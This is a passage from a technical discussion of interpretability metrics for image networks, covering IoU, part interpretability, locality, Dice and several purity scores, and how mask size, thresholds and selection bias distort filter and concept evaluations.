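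## Scoring the overlap between filter masks and part masks

Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pixels two masks share divided by the number in at least one of them. It is 0 when the masks share no pixels and 1 when they are identical. In the bird photograph, filter A's mask has 1,000 pixels, the head's mask has 800, and they share 600. Together they cover 1,000 + 800 − 600 = 1,200 pixels, so the IoU is 600/1,200, or 0.50. Filter A's mask also shares 300 pixels with the torso's 2,400-pixel mask, so their IoU is 300/3,100, or about 0.097.

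Researchers then need a cut-off to decide whether the filter matches a part. Zhang and colleagues use 0.2, at which filter A matches only the head. Bau and colleagues use 0.04, at which it also matches the torso. Zhang and colleagues argue that parts need a stricter cut-off than the colours and textures that Network Dissection also covers. The two groups also combine results across images differently, which can matter as much as the cut-off.

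### Pooling pixels or counting images

Network Dissection scores each filter by how well it outlines a concept. For every pair of filter and concept, Bau and colleagues count the pixels that the two masks share across the whole dataset and divide by the total number of pixels in at least one of them. If this pooled IoU exceeds 0.04, the filter counts as a detector of the concept. If several concepts pass, the filter is labeled with the highest-scoring one.

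Zhang and colleagues calculate a separate IoU for each image. For each part, they take the images that contain it and find the share in which the IoU exceeds 0.2. A filter's part interpretability is its highest share for any part, and a network's score is the average over its filters.

The results differ even with two photographs. The first is the one above. The second also shows an 800-pixel head, but filter A does not respond to it.

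| | Shared pixels | Pixels in either mask | IoU with the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| First photograph | 600 | 1,200 | 0.50 |
| Second photograph | 0 | 800 | 0 |
| Both, pooled | 600 | 2,000 | 0.30 |

The pooled IoU is 0.30, well above the 0.04 threshold, so Network Dissection would label filter A a head detector. The filter's part interpretability is one half, because it passes in one of the two photographs. The pooled score measures how well the filter outlines heads across both photographs together, while part interpretability measures how often it roughly finds one.

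Pooling gives more weight to photographs in which the part is large. Suppose a third photograph is a close-up in which the head covers 8,000 pixels. If filter A marks this head perfectly, the pooled IoU rises to 8,600/10,000, or 0.86. If the filter misses it, the pooled IoU falls to 600/10,000, or 0.06. Part interpretability changes much less, to two thirds in the first case and one third in the second, but it ignores how good each match is. An IoU of 0.21 counts as much as one of 0.95, while an IoU of 0.19 is not counted at all.

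The scores also treat images without the part differently. Bau and colleagues include every image that has at least one label of the same type, so for the head they include any image with part labels, such as a car with labelled wheels. If filter A marks 1,000 pixels of the car, the union grows by 1,000 pixels and the intersection stays the same. Adding thirteen such images to the original two photographs would lower the pooled IoU to 600/15,000, or exactly 0.04, and the filter would lose its label. Its part interpretability would still be one half, because only images with a head count towards it.

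Zhou, Bau and Torralba (2017), in *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, used the pooled score to track filters during training. One filter was labelled a road detector at first and a car detector later. When they retrained a scene recognition network to recognise objects, several filters that had detected other concepts came to detect dogs' heads or ears. If a filter's top two concepts have similar scores, a small change in the filter can change its label.

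The same work identified 49 object detectors in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, when the network was trained to recognise objects, and 81 when it was trained to recognise scenes. Bau and colleagues report that changing the 0.04 cut-off changes the number of detectors in every network but leaves the ranking of the networks stable. The counts are therefore better evidence of which networks have more detectors than of how many filters really detect something.

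### How size limits the score

IoU can't exceed the smaller mask's area divided by the larger mask's area, because the two masks share at most the smaller area and together cover at least the larger. A mask of 2,000 pixels that covers all 300 pixels of the bird's legs has an IoU of 300/2,000, or 0.15, so it fails at a cut-off of 0.2.

The table gives this limit for each part of the bird.

| Part | Pixels | Filter A's IoU | Highest possible IoU for a 1,000-pixel mask | Highest possible IoU for a 2,000-pixel mask |
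|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 800 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Torso | 2,400 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| Legs | 300 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Tail | 500 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

To pass a cut-off of 0.2, a mask's area must be more than a fifth of the part's area and less than five times it. At a cut-off of 0.04, the limits are a twenty-fifth of the part's area and twenty-five times it.

This makes small parts hard to match, because even one active cell in a late layer marks a large region. If that region is a circle 104 pixels wide, the measured average for the last layer of VGG-16, it contains about 8,500 pixels. A part then needs more than 1,700 pixels, the area of a square about 41 pixels wide, to pass the 0.2 threshold. Many eyes, ears and beaks in a 224 by 224 pixel photograph are smaller than this. A filter that detected every instance of such a small part would still have a part interpretability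 of 0 for that part. The region's size is only approximate, so this minimum part size is too.

Large parts are easier to match. A mask that lies entirely inside the torso matches it if it covers more than a fifth of the torso, wherever it falls. Different filters that respond to the shoulder, the belly and the back could therefore all match the torso.

The same limit applies to pooled IoU, with total mask areas in place of the areas of single masks. Network Dissection keeps the top 0.5% of each filter's activations, so its masks cover roughly 0.5% of the pixels in the dataset. If they also cover 0.5% of the pixels in the images that count towards a given concept, and the concept occupies 8% of those pixels, the pooled IoU can't exceed 0.5/8, or about 0.06, even for a perfect filter. Concepts that occupy more than 12.5% or less than 0.02% of the pixels can't pass the 0.04 cut-off. This cut-off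 is stricter than it looks, because it is close to the highest score the method allows for common concepts. Applying the 0.2 cut-off to pooled IoU would exclude any concept that occupies more than 2.5% of the pixels.

### Choosing the best part

Part interpretability uses only the part that a filter matches most often. This is reasonable because filters aren't assigned parts in advance. But choosing the best of several results tends to inflate the score, especially when there are few images. Suppose that, for each of four parts, a filter has a 30% chance of passing in each image, independently. With 10 images per part, its highest pass rate among the four parts would average about 0.45. With 100 images per part, it would average about 0.35, still above the true rate of 0.30.

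Some parts may also be visible in far more images than others. If a bird's legs are visible in only five photographs out of a hundred and a filter passes in four of them, its part interpretability is at least 0.8. What it marks in the other 95 photographs has no effect on its score for the legs. Zhang and colleagues omit the tail for cows, horses and sheep, which leaves four parts for these animals, while cats and dogs have five. A filter for cats or dogs therefore has one more part it could match.

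A filter can also match two parts in the same image. For example, its mask might cover 500 pixels of an 800-pixel head and an adjoining 500 pixels of a 2,400-pixel torso. Its IoU would be 500/1,300, or 0.38, with the head and 500/2,900, or 0.17, with the torso. If the torso were only 1,500 pixels, the second figure would rise to 0.25 and the filter would match both parts. If this happened in every photograph, the filter's part interpretability would be 1, the same as for a filter that marked the head perfectly.

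### What the interpretable CNN scored

Zhang and colleagues tested their design on four early classifiers: AlexNet, VGG-16, VGG-M and VGG-S. They applied the mask and the loss to the filters in the last convolutional layer, then added another layer of such filters on top. They left out residual networks, whose connections between distant layers mix the patterns of different filters in one feature map. The ordinary and interpretable versions both started from networks already trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and both received further training on the same animal images.

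The table shows average part interpretability on PASCAL-Part. In the one-animal tests, the researchers trained a separate network to recognise each of six animals and averaged the results. In the six-animal tests, one network distinguished all six, and the researchers scored each filter on photographs of the animal that activated it most.

| Network | One animal: ordinary | One animal: interpretable | Six animals: ordinary | Six animals: interpretable |
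|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.348 | 0.654 | – | – |
| VGG-16 | 0.495 | 0.770 | 0.723 | 0.897 |
| VGG-M | 0.357 | 0.708 | 0.502 | 0.734 |
| VGG-S | 0.257 | 0.390 | 0.435 | 0.601 |

The interpretable version had the higher average in every comparison. The score for an individual animal fell in only one case, the sheep in VGG-S, from 0.287 to 0.251. The interpretable VGG-16 was less accurate than the ordinary one at recognising single animals (95.4% against 98.7%) but more accurate at telling the six apart (91.6% against 89.7%).

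These figures come from older networks and are mainly of historical interest. But with any overlap score, part of a gap like this one may come from the size and shape of the masks. The 0.5% threshold keeps the same share of activations in both versions, so the interpretable filters don't have more active cells in total, but the location of those cells may still raise their scores.

One reason is that the interpretable CNN's mask layer weakens activations near the peak before the threshold is applied. On a 14 by 14 map with the default settings, it multiplies the cells next to the peak by about 0.71. Suppose a filter peaks at 10 in one photograph, where a neighbouring cell has an activation of 8, and at 7 in another. Both peaks are on the head, and the threshold keeps the two highest activations across both photographs. Without the mask layer, these are the 10 and the 8, so the filter has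 an empty mask in the second photograph and can pass only in the first. With the mask layer, the 8 becomes 5.7, so the threshold keeps the 10 and the 7, and the filter can pass in both. Its part interpretability could rise from 0.5 to 1 without any change in what it responds to.

The mask layer also removes activations far from the peak, which makes the filter mask more compact. Suppose the head is a disc 72 pixels wide and each active cell marks a circle 104 pixels wide. If three active cells lie side by side with the middle one at the centre of the head, the circles overlap and the IoU is 0.34. If one is at the centre of the head and the other two are far away, the circles cover more than twice the area and the IoU is 0.16, so the filter fails. A filter that represents one part shouldn't have those distant activations. The higher score would reflect a real improvement in the filter if the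 loss removed them during training, but not if the mask layer only hid them afterwards. Even then, the score would still describe the information available to the later layers of the network, because they receive only the masked map.

A third effect could raise the scores in the six-animal tests. The threshold keeps about one cell per image on average. If Zhang and colleagues calculated it over equal numbers of photographs of all six animals, a filter that responds only to dogs would have about six active cells in each dog photograph and none in the others. They score that filter only on the dog photographs, where its masks are larger and never empty. Their loss encourages each filter to respond to a single animal, so this effect would raise the interpretable version's scores more.

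The published results don't show how large these effects are. Zhang and colleagues used other scores to test networks that had the mask layer but not the loss, but they reported part interpretability only for the complete design and the original network. The complete design also has an extra layer, and they tested ordinary networks with an extra layer only for location instability. In the one-animal results, VGG-S filters averaged only 0.390 even with the mask layer, which suggests that the layer doesn't guarantee a high score. A direct test would be to apply the mask to an ordinary network's feature maps only when scoring them. Any increase in part interpretability would then come from the mask alone.

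The size limit may also explain some of the differences between animals. In the interpretable VGG-16, cats and cows scored lowest, at 0.653 and 0.683, while birds and dogs scored highest, at 0.818 and 0.900. When Zhang and colleagues named filters by hand, they assigned 88.5% of the cat filters and 46.2% of the cow filters to the eyes, nose or mouth, but only 15.3% of the dog filters and none of the bird filters. Because the scoring merges eyes and noses into the head, a filter that marks an eye has to cover more than a fifth of the head to pass. The cat filters may therefore have been more precise than their score suggests, although four animals are too few to confirm this.

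### Choosing the best concept in each image

Recent work also applies IoU to learned concepts that don't correspond to single filters. *CFM* (Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) describes a model built on CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. The model divides an image into 196 patches and describes each one as a combination of concepts from a learned set of 8,192. On average, 12 concepts are active in each patch. The patches in which a concept is active form its mask.

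Locality measures the overlap between concepts and labelled parts. It is the highest IoU each labelled part in an image has with any concept, averaged over images and parts. The paper's main text describes the maximum as being over parts, but the formula in the appendix takes it over concepts. CFM scored 44.3% on PartImageNet and 44.5% on COCO-Stuff, which has labels for objects and for background regions.

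Part interpretability starts with a filter and looks for the part it matches best, while locality starts with a part and looks for the concept that matches it best. A model could therefore score well on locality even if most of its concepts matched nothing. The best concept can also change from image to image. Suppose two concepts have these IoU values with the head in two photographs:

| | First photograph | Second photograph | Average |
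|---|---|---|---|
| Concept 1 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| Concept 2 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Best in each photograph | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

Locality is 0.55, although neither concept averages more than 0.32. High locality means that some active concept usually outlines the part fairly well, but it may be a different concept each time.

Wittenmayer and colleagues also report a consistency score, which requires the same concept to be used for a part in every image. It averages each concept's IoU with the part over the images in which both are present, then takes the highest average. CFM's consistency on PartImageNet was only 15.3%, about a third of its locality. Even this score leaves out images in which the concept is inactive. Filter A would score 0.50 for the two photographs at the start of this section, because only the first would count.

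The two scores can move in opposite directions. The next table shows results on PartImageNet for different versions of CFM. All of them were trained on ImageNet, so the default version's scores differ slightly from those in the main results.

| Version of CFM | Locality (%) | Consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 active concepts per patch | 39.9 | 16.0 |
| 12 active concepts per patch (default) | 43.4 | 15.4 |
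| 32 active concepts per patch | 47.5 | 14.0 |
| 128 active concepts per patch | 50.2 | 13.1 |
| Default, without smoothing of similar patches | 43.2 | 11.8 |
| A simpler method of limiting active concepts | 48.0 | 2.8 |

Locality rises steadily with the number of active concepts. Wittenmayer and colleagues interpret this as better localisation, and denser activations may indeed produce more complete outlines. But the maximum would tend to rise anyway, because more active concepts give more regions to choose from. The size of the concept set matters less. They found that scores were stable for sets of about 4,000 to 16,000 concepts, which fits the explanation based on choice because the number of active concepts per patch stayed the same. Choosing the best concept for each part on one set of images and measuring its IoU on another would show how much of the increase comes from having more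 choice.

The last two rows show why locality shouldn't be used alone. Removing the step that smooths the features of similar patches lowered the model's average score for labelling image regions from 41.4% to 28.3% but hardly changed locality. The simpler training method in the last row had higher locality than the default, but almost none of its concepts consistently matched the same part.

Comparisons between models, like comparisons between filters, depend on how the masks are constructed. Two methods compared with CFM had locality scores of only 17.9% and 20.0% on COCO-Stuff. They assign concepts to whole images, so Wittenmayer and colleagues had to use a separate technique to estimate which pixels each concept came from. Some of CFM's large advantage may therefore reflect this technique rather than the concepts.

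CFM's scores are adapted from *Interpretable 3D Neural Object Volumes for Robust Conceptual Reasoning* (Pham, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025), which points out a further limitation. Overlap does not measure how much each pixel matters to the classification, so a concept can match a part closely and still have little influence on the class the network chooses. For example, a filter with an IoU of 0.9 for birds' heads might contribute almost nothing to recognising birds.

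### Precision, recall and Dice

IoU combines two kinds of error in one number, so a low score doesn't show whether a mask is too large, too small or in the wrong place. Precision and recall measure the two errors separately. Precision is the share of the filter's mask that lies on the part, and recall is the share of the part that the mask covers. For filter A and the head, precision is 600/1,000, or 0.60, and recall is 600/800, or 0.75. The table also includes two other masks that match the head badly for opposite reasons.

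| Mask and part | Precision | Recall | IoU | Dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A and the head | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Filter A and the torso | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 100 pixels inside the head | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| 5,000 pixels covering the whole head | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

The last two masks have similar IoU values, and both fail the 0.2 threshold. The first comes from a filter that might represent the beak or an eye, and its perfect precision makes it worth a closer look. The second covers the head only because it covers half of the photograph. Precision and recall are both needed, since a single pixel on the head has perfect precision and a mask of the whole image has perfect recall.

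Lowering the threshold adds pixels to the filter's mask, so recall can only rise or stay the same, while precision usually falls. The head filter in the earlier example with 1,000 photographs had a precision of 100% but a recall of 6%, so its IoU would be low. Reporting precision and recall alongside IoU would distinguish this filter from one that responds to the wrong part.

Dice, another common overlap score, is twice the number of shared pixels divided by the sum of the two masks' areas. For filter A and the head, it is 1,200/1,800, or 0.67. Dice can be calculated from IoU as 2 × IoU/(1 + IoU), so it adds no information about a single image. An IoU cut-off of 0.2 is equivalent to a Dice cut-off of 0.33, and both give the same part interpretability. Dice is higher than IoU when masks partly overlap, so the two scores can't be compared directly.

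Dice and IoU can rank filters differently when scores are averaged over several images, because Dice raises middling scores the most. A filter with an IoU of 0.50 in each of two images averages 0.50, while one with IoUs of 1.00 and 0.02 averages 0.51. With Dice, the first filter averages 0.67 and the second 0.52.

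## Purity, or whether a filter responds to one part only

Filter A's precision for the head is 0.60, but precision doesn't show where the other 40% of the response lies. It could all be on the torso, in which case the filter would respond to two parts, or it could be scattered over the whole photograph, in which case the filter might just be a noisy head filter. Purity scores take the whole response into account. Researchers have built them from activation values, pixels, landmarks and attributions, and the same filter can be pure by one score and impure by another.

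### Activation purity

Zhang and colleagues introduced activation purity, which they call "semantic purity", to test whether their loss makes each filter respond in one place. They measure it on the feature maps after ReLU but before the mask layer, which would remove stray activations. They add up the activation inside the template around each filter's peak, across all filters in the layer, and divide it by the total activation in all the filters' maps.

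A cell is inside the template if the template's value there is positive. Apart from a constant factor, the value near the peak is 1 − β*d*/*n*, where *n* is the width of the feature map, *d* is the number of horizontal and vertical steps from the peak, and β is about 4. This is positive when *d* is less than *n*/β. On a 14 by 14 map, *n*/β is 3.5, so the template covers every cell within three steps of the peak. There is 1 cell at zero steps, 4 at one step, 8 at two and 12 at three, which makes a diamond of 25 cells.

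A filter with the same activation in all 196 cells would therefore have a purity of 25/196, or about 0.13. This is the baseline for other results. It is lower for peaks near the edge of the map, falling to 0.05 in a corner, where only 10 cells of the diamond remain.

To isolate the effect of the loss, Zhang and colleagues compared networks that had only the mask layer with networks that also had the loss. Each network recognised a single kind of animal, and the table gives averages over the animals.

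| Network | PASCAL-Part: mask layer only | PASCAL-Part: with the loss | ILSVRC: mask layer only | ILSVRC: with the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.370 | 0.566 | 0.372 | 0.595 |
| VGG-M | 0.253 | 0.465 | 0.285 | 0.459 |
| VGG-S | 0.217 | 0.406 | 0.226 | 0.420 |

The loss raised purity for every animal in both datasets. For VGG-16 on PASCAL-Part, purity rose from 0.370 to 0.566. A filter that puts 28% of its activation in the diamond and spreads the rest evenly over the map has a purity of 0.370, and one that puts 50% in the diamond has a purity of 0.566.

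This is a real change in the filters, but it is weak evidence that they represent parts. The loss rewards activation in the same cells that the score counts, so a network trained with it should score well. More surprisingly, 43% of the activation in VGG-16 lay outside the diamond even with the loss. Part interpretability doesn't measure this activation because the mask layer removes it first.

The level of 0.13 also assumes that every cell is active. After ReLU, many cells may be zero, and a map with few active cells scores higher by chance because the peak always counts as inside. The next table assumes equally strong active cells at random positions, with the peak away from the edge.

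| Active cells | Average purity |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.17 |
| 196 | 0.13 |

A filter with two active cells at random positions has, on average, about the same purity as the filters in the interpretable VGG-16. If the loss left each filter with fewer active cells, purity would rise even if those cells were no closer together. Reporting the number of active cells alongside purity would show whether this happened.

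Strong filters also affect purity more than weak ones, because the formula adds up activation over the whole layer before dividing. Suppose one filter has a total activation of 1,000, with 90% of it in the diamond, and nine others have a total of 100 each, with 10% in the diamond. The layer's purity is 990/1,900, or 0.52, while the average of the ten filters' own purities is 0.18. The loss can greatly change how strongly filters activate. In one test with several animals, the average peak of VGG-16's filters on their target animal was 948.9 with the loss and 40.5 without it. Purity would rise if a few compact filters became much stronger than the rest, but would not change if every filter became stronger by the same factor.

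The size of the diamond, which depends on β, also matters. Zhang and colleagues set β to about 4 but updated it during training, so two networks could end up with diamonds of different sizes.

| β | Furthest cell counted | Cells in the diamond | Purity of uniform activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 steps | 41 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 3 steps | 25 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 2 steps | 13 | 0.07 |

At the default setting, the diamond is 7 cells across, which is 112 pixels in a photograph 224 pixels wide. A bird's head, its neck and some of its torso can all fit inside, so a filter that responds to all three may have a purity of 1. A filter for a cat's eyes may score only 0.5 in a close-up where the eyes are more than three cells apart, because the diamond is centered on one eye and misses the other. The diamond also moves with the peak, so a filter can score 1 without responding to the same part in every photograph.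 Purity measures how compact a response is, and checking whether the response falls on one part requires annotations.

### Inconsistency

Shen and colleagues calculate a filter's inconsistency as the entropy of the shares of its mask that fall on each annotated concept, pooling the pixels over all test images. The entropy is 0 if all the pixels fall on one concept and rises as they spread over more concepts.

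In the example photograph, filter A has 60% of its mask on the head, 30% on the torso and 10% on the background. With natural logarithms, these shares contribute 0.306, 0.361 and 0.230, for an entropy of 0.898. An equal split among 2.45 concepts, if that were possible, would have the same entropy. The table compares filter A's mask with some others and includes each mask's highest IoU with a named part.

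| Mask | Inconsistency | Highest IoU with a part |
|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 0.898 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 pixels chosen at random | 1.11 | 0.08 |
| 200 pixels on each of the five concepts | 1.61 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 pixels of background | 0 | 0 |
| 100 pixels inside the torso | 0 | 0.042 |

The last mask is perfectly pure, but it covers only a twenty-fourth of the torso. It may come from a filter for a patch of shoulder, or from one that happened to have a single small response there. Inconsistency can't distinguish a filter that represents a part from one that responds to a small piece of it, so it must be read together with an overlap score.

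Entropy also reflects how the rest of the mask is spread over the other concepts, which precision does not. A filter with 60% of its mask on the head and 10% on each of the other four concepts has the same precision for the head as filter A, which mixes the head with only one other part, but its inconsistency is higher, at 1.23.

Filter A's 0.898 is only moderately better than the 1.11 of a random mask. That chance level depends on how much of the photograph each concept covers, because a random mask's shares match the concepts' areas. If the same bird filled 5% of the photograph instead of 40%, a random mask would score about 0.25. It would look purer than filter A does in the original photograph, just because most of the image is background. Purity scores therefore need a baseline from the same images, which Shen and colleagues build by shuffling feature maps between images.

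The highest possible score also rises with the number of concepts. It is 1.10 for faces (three concepts), 1.39 for cats (four), 1.61 for birds (five) and 2.48 for a single network that classifies six animals (twelve). Dividing each score by its maximum would put the scores on one scale but wouldn't correct for the different areas of the concepts.

The inconsistency measured for the same filter depends on the threshold. If filter A's 200 strongest pixels are all on the head, a strict threshold that keeps only those pixels gives an inconsistency of 0. The usual threshold gives 0.898, and one low enough to keep the whole photograph gives 1.11, the same as a random mask.

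Large masks count for more, as they do in pooled IoU. Suppose a filter marks 100 pixels of the head in each of nine photographs and 900 pixels of the torso in a tenth, which is a close-up. Half of its pixels are on each part, so its inconsistency is 0.69, the same as for a filter that responds equally to both parts. If each photograph counted equally, the head's share would be 0.9, the torso's would be 0.1, and the inconsistency would be 0.33.

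#### When the shares don't add up to 1

The entropy formula only makes sense if every pixel in the mask belongs to exactly one concept. Nested labels make the shares add up to more than 1. Unlabelled pixels make them add up to less, which is easy to miss because it makes filters look better.

Without a background concept, filter A's shares would be 0.6 and 0.3, which add up to 0.9. Its inconsistency would fall from 0.898 to 0.668, though the filter is the same. Worse, a filter with 5% of its mask on the head and 95% on unlabelled pixels would score only 0.15. A filter with 37% on the head and the rest unlabelled would score 0.37, the highest value possible for a filter that touches only one labelled part. Below 37%, a smaller share on the head gives a lower inconsistency, so the filter looks purer.

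Shen and colleagues avoid this for single animals by treating the background as a concept. Another solution is to divide each share by the total that falls on labelled parts. Filter A's shares become two thirds and one third, and its score is 0.64. But the filter with 5% on the head then scores 0, because nearly all of its response is ignored. Reporting the share of the mask that lies on any labelled part would identify such a filter.

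### Homogeneity and singleness

Because CUB marks parts as points, researchers can count the landmarks a mask covers but can't measure the share of the mask on each part. In *Comprehensible Convolutional Neural Networks via Guided Concept Learning*, Wickramanayake, Hsu and Lee (2021) use two such counts to evaluate a network whose filters learn to match phrases such as "red leg" from written descriptions of the images.

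Homogeneity is the share of the images activating a filter in which it covers its most frequent part. If 100 images activate a filter and it covers the head, its most frequent part, in 90 of them, its homogeneity is 0.90. Singleness measures how many parts a filter covers at once. It is the average of a score given to each image, which is 1 if the filter covers one part, 1/2 if it covers two and 1/3 if it covers three.

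Wickramanayake and colleagues group the landmarks into four parts (head, torso, legs and tail). A filter covers a part if its region contains at least one of that part's points. If the region contains no points, they count it as background. Without this grouping, a filter that covered a whole head would have low singleness, because the beak, eyes, crown, nape, forehead and throat all have their own points.

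Homogeneity needs singleness as a check. A filter that marks the entire bird in every image covers the head every time, so its homogeneity is 1, but its singleness is 0.25. A filter that marks one part at a time, but a different part in each image, has high singleness but low homogeneity. The table compares these and other imaginary filters on all the scores so far. It assumes a 14 by 14 map, equally strong activations and a bird with the proportions of the example photograph.

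| What the filter marks | Activation purity | Inconsistency | Homogeneity | Singleness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A spot on the head in half the images, on the tail in the other half | 1 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 1 |
| The whole bird | About 0.3 | 1.08 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Both legs, standing five cells apart | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A spot on the head | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The leg filter shows the clearest disagreement. It responds only to legs, but activation purity counts its response to the second leg as stray.

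Wickramanayake and colleagues give a table of values for two example filters from each of five networks they trained to recognise 37 families of birds. The networks include their own CCNN, Zhang and colleagues' interpretable CNN, and an early part-prototype network called ProtoPNet.

| Network | Filter | Homogeneity | Singleness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCNN | 106 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| CCNN | 64 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
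| ProtoPNet | 344 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| ProtoPNet | 7 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Interpretable CNN | 484 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Interpretable CNN | 504 | 0.24 | 0.77 |

ProtoPNet's filters cover the same part fairly reliably but usually cover another part as well. Filter 504 of the interpretable CNN covers its most common part in fewer than a quarter of the images, even though the loss trains filters to respond in one place. Two examples can't represent a whole network, but the distributions over all filters are consistent with them. CCNN had the largest share of filters with high homogeneity and with singleness above 0.9, while singleness in the other networks peaked around 0.7.

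The comparison favours CCNN because only its filters learned from descriptions that name parts. Both scores also depend on the size of a filter's region, because a larger region contains more points, which tends to raise homogeneity and lower singleness. The scores don't measure how far the region extends beyond a point, so a filter whose region touches only the edge of the head scores the same as one whose region covers it exactly, if both regions contain the same points.

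### Purity of the strongest patches

PIP-Net purity, a simpler measure named after a prototype network, is the share of a prototype's ten strongest image patches that contain the landmark found most often in them. If that landmark is the throat and it appears in eight of the ten patches, the purity is 0.8. The measure is similar to homogeneity, but it uses a patch of fixed size instead of the filter's own region and excludes all responses outside the top ten.

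The patch size can determine the result. Suppose a prototype always peaks near a bird's throat and, in its ten strongest images, the point marking the throat lies 5, 8, 10, 12, 15, 18, 20, 22, 25 and 30 pixels to the left of the peak.

| Width of the patch | Patches that contain the throat | Purity |
|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | 2 | 0.2 |
| 32 pixels | 5 | 0.5 |
| 64 pixels | 10 | 1.0 |

A patch as large as the whole photograph would give every prototype a purity of 1 if at least one landmark were visible in all ten images. Extra landmarks in a patch do not lower the score, because it uses only the most frequent one. However, a prototype that reliably marks a piece of the wing far from every landmark scores 0.

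Picking the best of 15 landmarks also raises the purity score of a prototype that has learned nothing. A patch 32 pixels wide covers 2% of a photograph 224 pixels wide, so a randomly placed patch contains any given landmark about 2% of the time. With ten patches and 15 independent landmarks, the most frequent landmark would appear in about 12% of the patches on average. Real landmarks cluster on the bird, which lowers this figure.

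Besides DisParQ's 54.5%, Pardyl and colleagues report 37.3% on CUB for PIP-Net before training on class labels and 47.0% after. Two sparse autoencoders, which break a network's features into a large set of concepts with only a few active at a time, scored 8.7% and 6.9%. Scores this low would be hard to distinguish from those of randomly placed patches of about this size.

Extra parts can lower pattern purity, which Michalski and colleagues use with FunnyBirds, because it counts combinations of parts. If a prototype's strongest patches show the beak alone in five images and the beak with an eye in the other five, the prototype has two patterns. Its pattern purity falls, while its PIP-Net purity is 1. Exact masks make this count reliable. With hand-placed points, a small shift of the patch could add or remove a landmark and create a new combination.

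### Attribution-weighted pureness

A mask gives the same weight to a pixel that barely passed the threshold and one that drove the whole response. In *Escaping Plato's Cave*, Pham, Schiele and colleagues (2025) replace the mask with an attribution map, which estimates how much each pixel contributed to a concept. For each image, they find the share of positive attribution on each annotated part and calculate the entropy of these shares. They call the result pureness, although a lower value is better.

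The weights can change a filter's score considerably. Suppose filter A's pixels each have an attribution of 3 on the head and 0.5 elsewhere. The head then receives 1,800 of the 2,000 units of attribution, or 90%, and the torso receives 7.5%. Pureness is 0.29, compared with 0.67 if every pixel in the mask had the same weight, because filter A's responses to the torso are widespread but weak.

The remaining 2.5% lies on the background. Pham and colleagues take the entropy over annotated parts only, so the shares don't have to add up to 1. This may have affected their comparison of concept-based methods on PASCAL-Part. Their own classifier, CAVE, represents each object as a three-dimensional volume.

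| Method | Pureness (lower is better) | IoU | Share of attribution on annotated parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net, ResNet-50 | 0.330 | 0.062 | 0.216 |
| PIP-Net, ConvNeXt | 0.425 | 0.076 | 0.205 |
| CRAFT | 0.483 | 0.065 | 0.266 |
| PCX | 0.555 | 0.081 | 0.301 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.622 | 0.117 | 0.330 |
| CAVE | 0.636 | 0.152 | 0.376 |
| ProtoPNet | 0.680 | 0.108 | 0.240 |
| TesNet | 0.694 | 0.120 | 0.242 |
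| MCD | 0.725 | 0.149 | 0.334 |
| ICE | 0.983 | 0.115 | 0.246 |

PIP-Net has the best pureness score, 0.33, but less than a quarter of its attribution lies on annotated parts. A hypothetical concept with 21.6% of its attribution on one part and the rest on none would also score 0.33. The match may be a coincidence, because each figure is an average over many concepts and images. Low coverage doesn't guarantee a good score, since ICE has similar coverage and the worst pureness. Still, if the entropy counted unlabelled attribution as an extra part, the hypothetical concept's score would worsen to 0.52, so PIP-Net's lead could shrink or disappear.

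The four methods with the best pureness also have the four lowest IoU scores. We would expect this pattern from small regions, like the 100-pixel mask inside the torso, because a concept that marks a tiny area rarely crosses from one part into another but also covers little of any part.

CAVE ranked first on all the other interpretability scores in the comparison but only sixth on pureness. Pham and colleagues attribute this to the annotations. If a concept represents a whole wheel but the annotators labelled the rim and the tyre separately, the concept gets a worse score (0.69 instead of 0 for an equal split), although it is meaningful to a person. The objection is fair, but it applies to every method in the table, so it would explain CAVE's rank only if CAVE's concepts span several labels more often than those of the other methods. This is plausible, because CAVE's higher IoU and coverage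 suggest that its concepts are larger. Scoring all the methods again with merged labels would test it.

### Foreground purity and splitting a part

Pardyl and colleagues treat all of a model's concepts together as a way of dividing up the object, rather than scoring one filter's response. In clustering, purity usually means the share of items that belong to the most common category in their group. Foreground purity applies this idea to the object's pixels. Each concept is named after the part it marks most often, and the score rises as more pixels have a concept named after the part they belong to.

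In the example photograph, the bird has 4,000 pixels, of which 2,400 are torso. A single concept that covered the whole bird would be named "torso" and have a purity of 2,400/4,000, or 0.60. Four concepts that matched the four parts exactly would have a purity of 1. Forty concepts that each covered a tenth of one part would also have a purity of 1, because every pixel would still belong to a concept named after its part. Splitting a part into several concepts therefore doesn't lower purity, but it does lower overlap scores, since each of the forty concepts would have an IoU of only 0.1 with its part.

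Leaving pixels unassigned can also inflate purity. Suppose a model gives 3,000 of the bird's pixels a concept with the right name and 1,000 a concept with the wrong one, for a purity of 0.75. If it left 800 of the wrong ones without a concept and the score ignored them, purity would rise to 3,000/3,200, or 0.94. Counting unassigned pixels as errors would keep it at 0.75. DisParQ's purity can't be inflated this way because the method assigns every location to exactly one concept. The risk is greater for methods whose concepts overlap or fail to activate, especially when researchers keep only the 16 strongest concepts in each image, as Pardyl and colleagues did for several of these methods.

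The table shows Pardyl and colleagues' results on PartImageNet for methods trained without class labels. PatchSAE, TopK SAE and MSAE are sparse autoencoders. Impurity, which they borrow from the work on CFM, also measures whether a concept covers a single part, and lower is better. The last column gives locality, the overlap score reported earlier for CFM.

| Method | Concepts available | Foreground purity (%) | Impurity | Locality (%) |
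|---|---|---|---|---|
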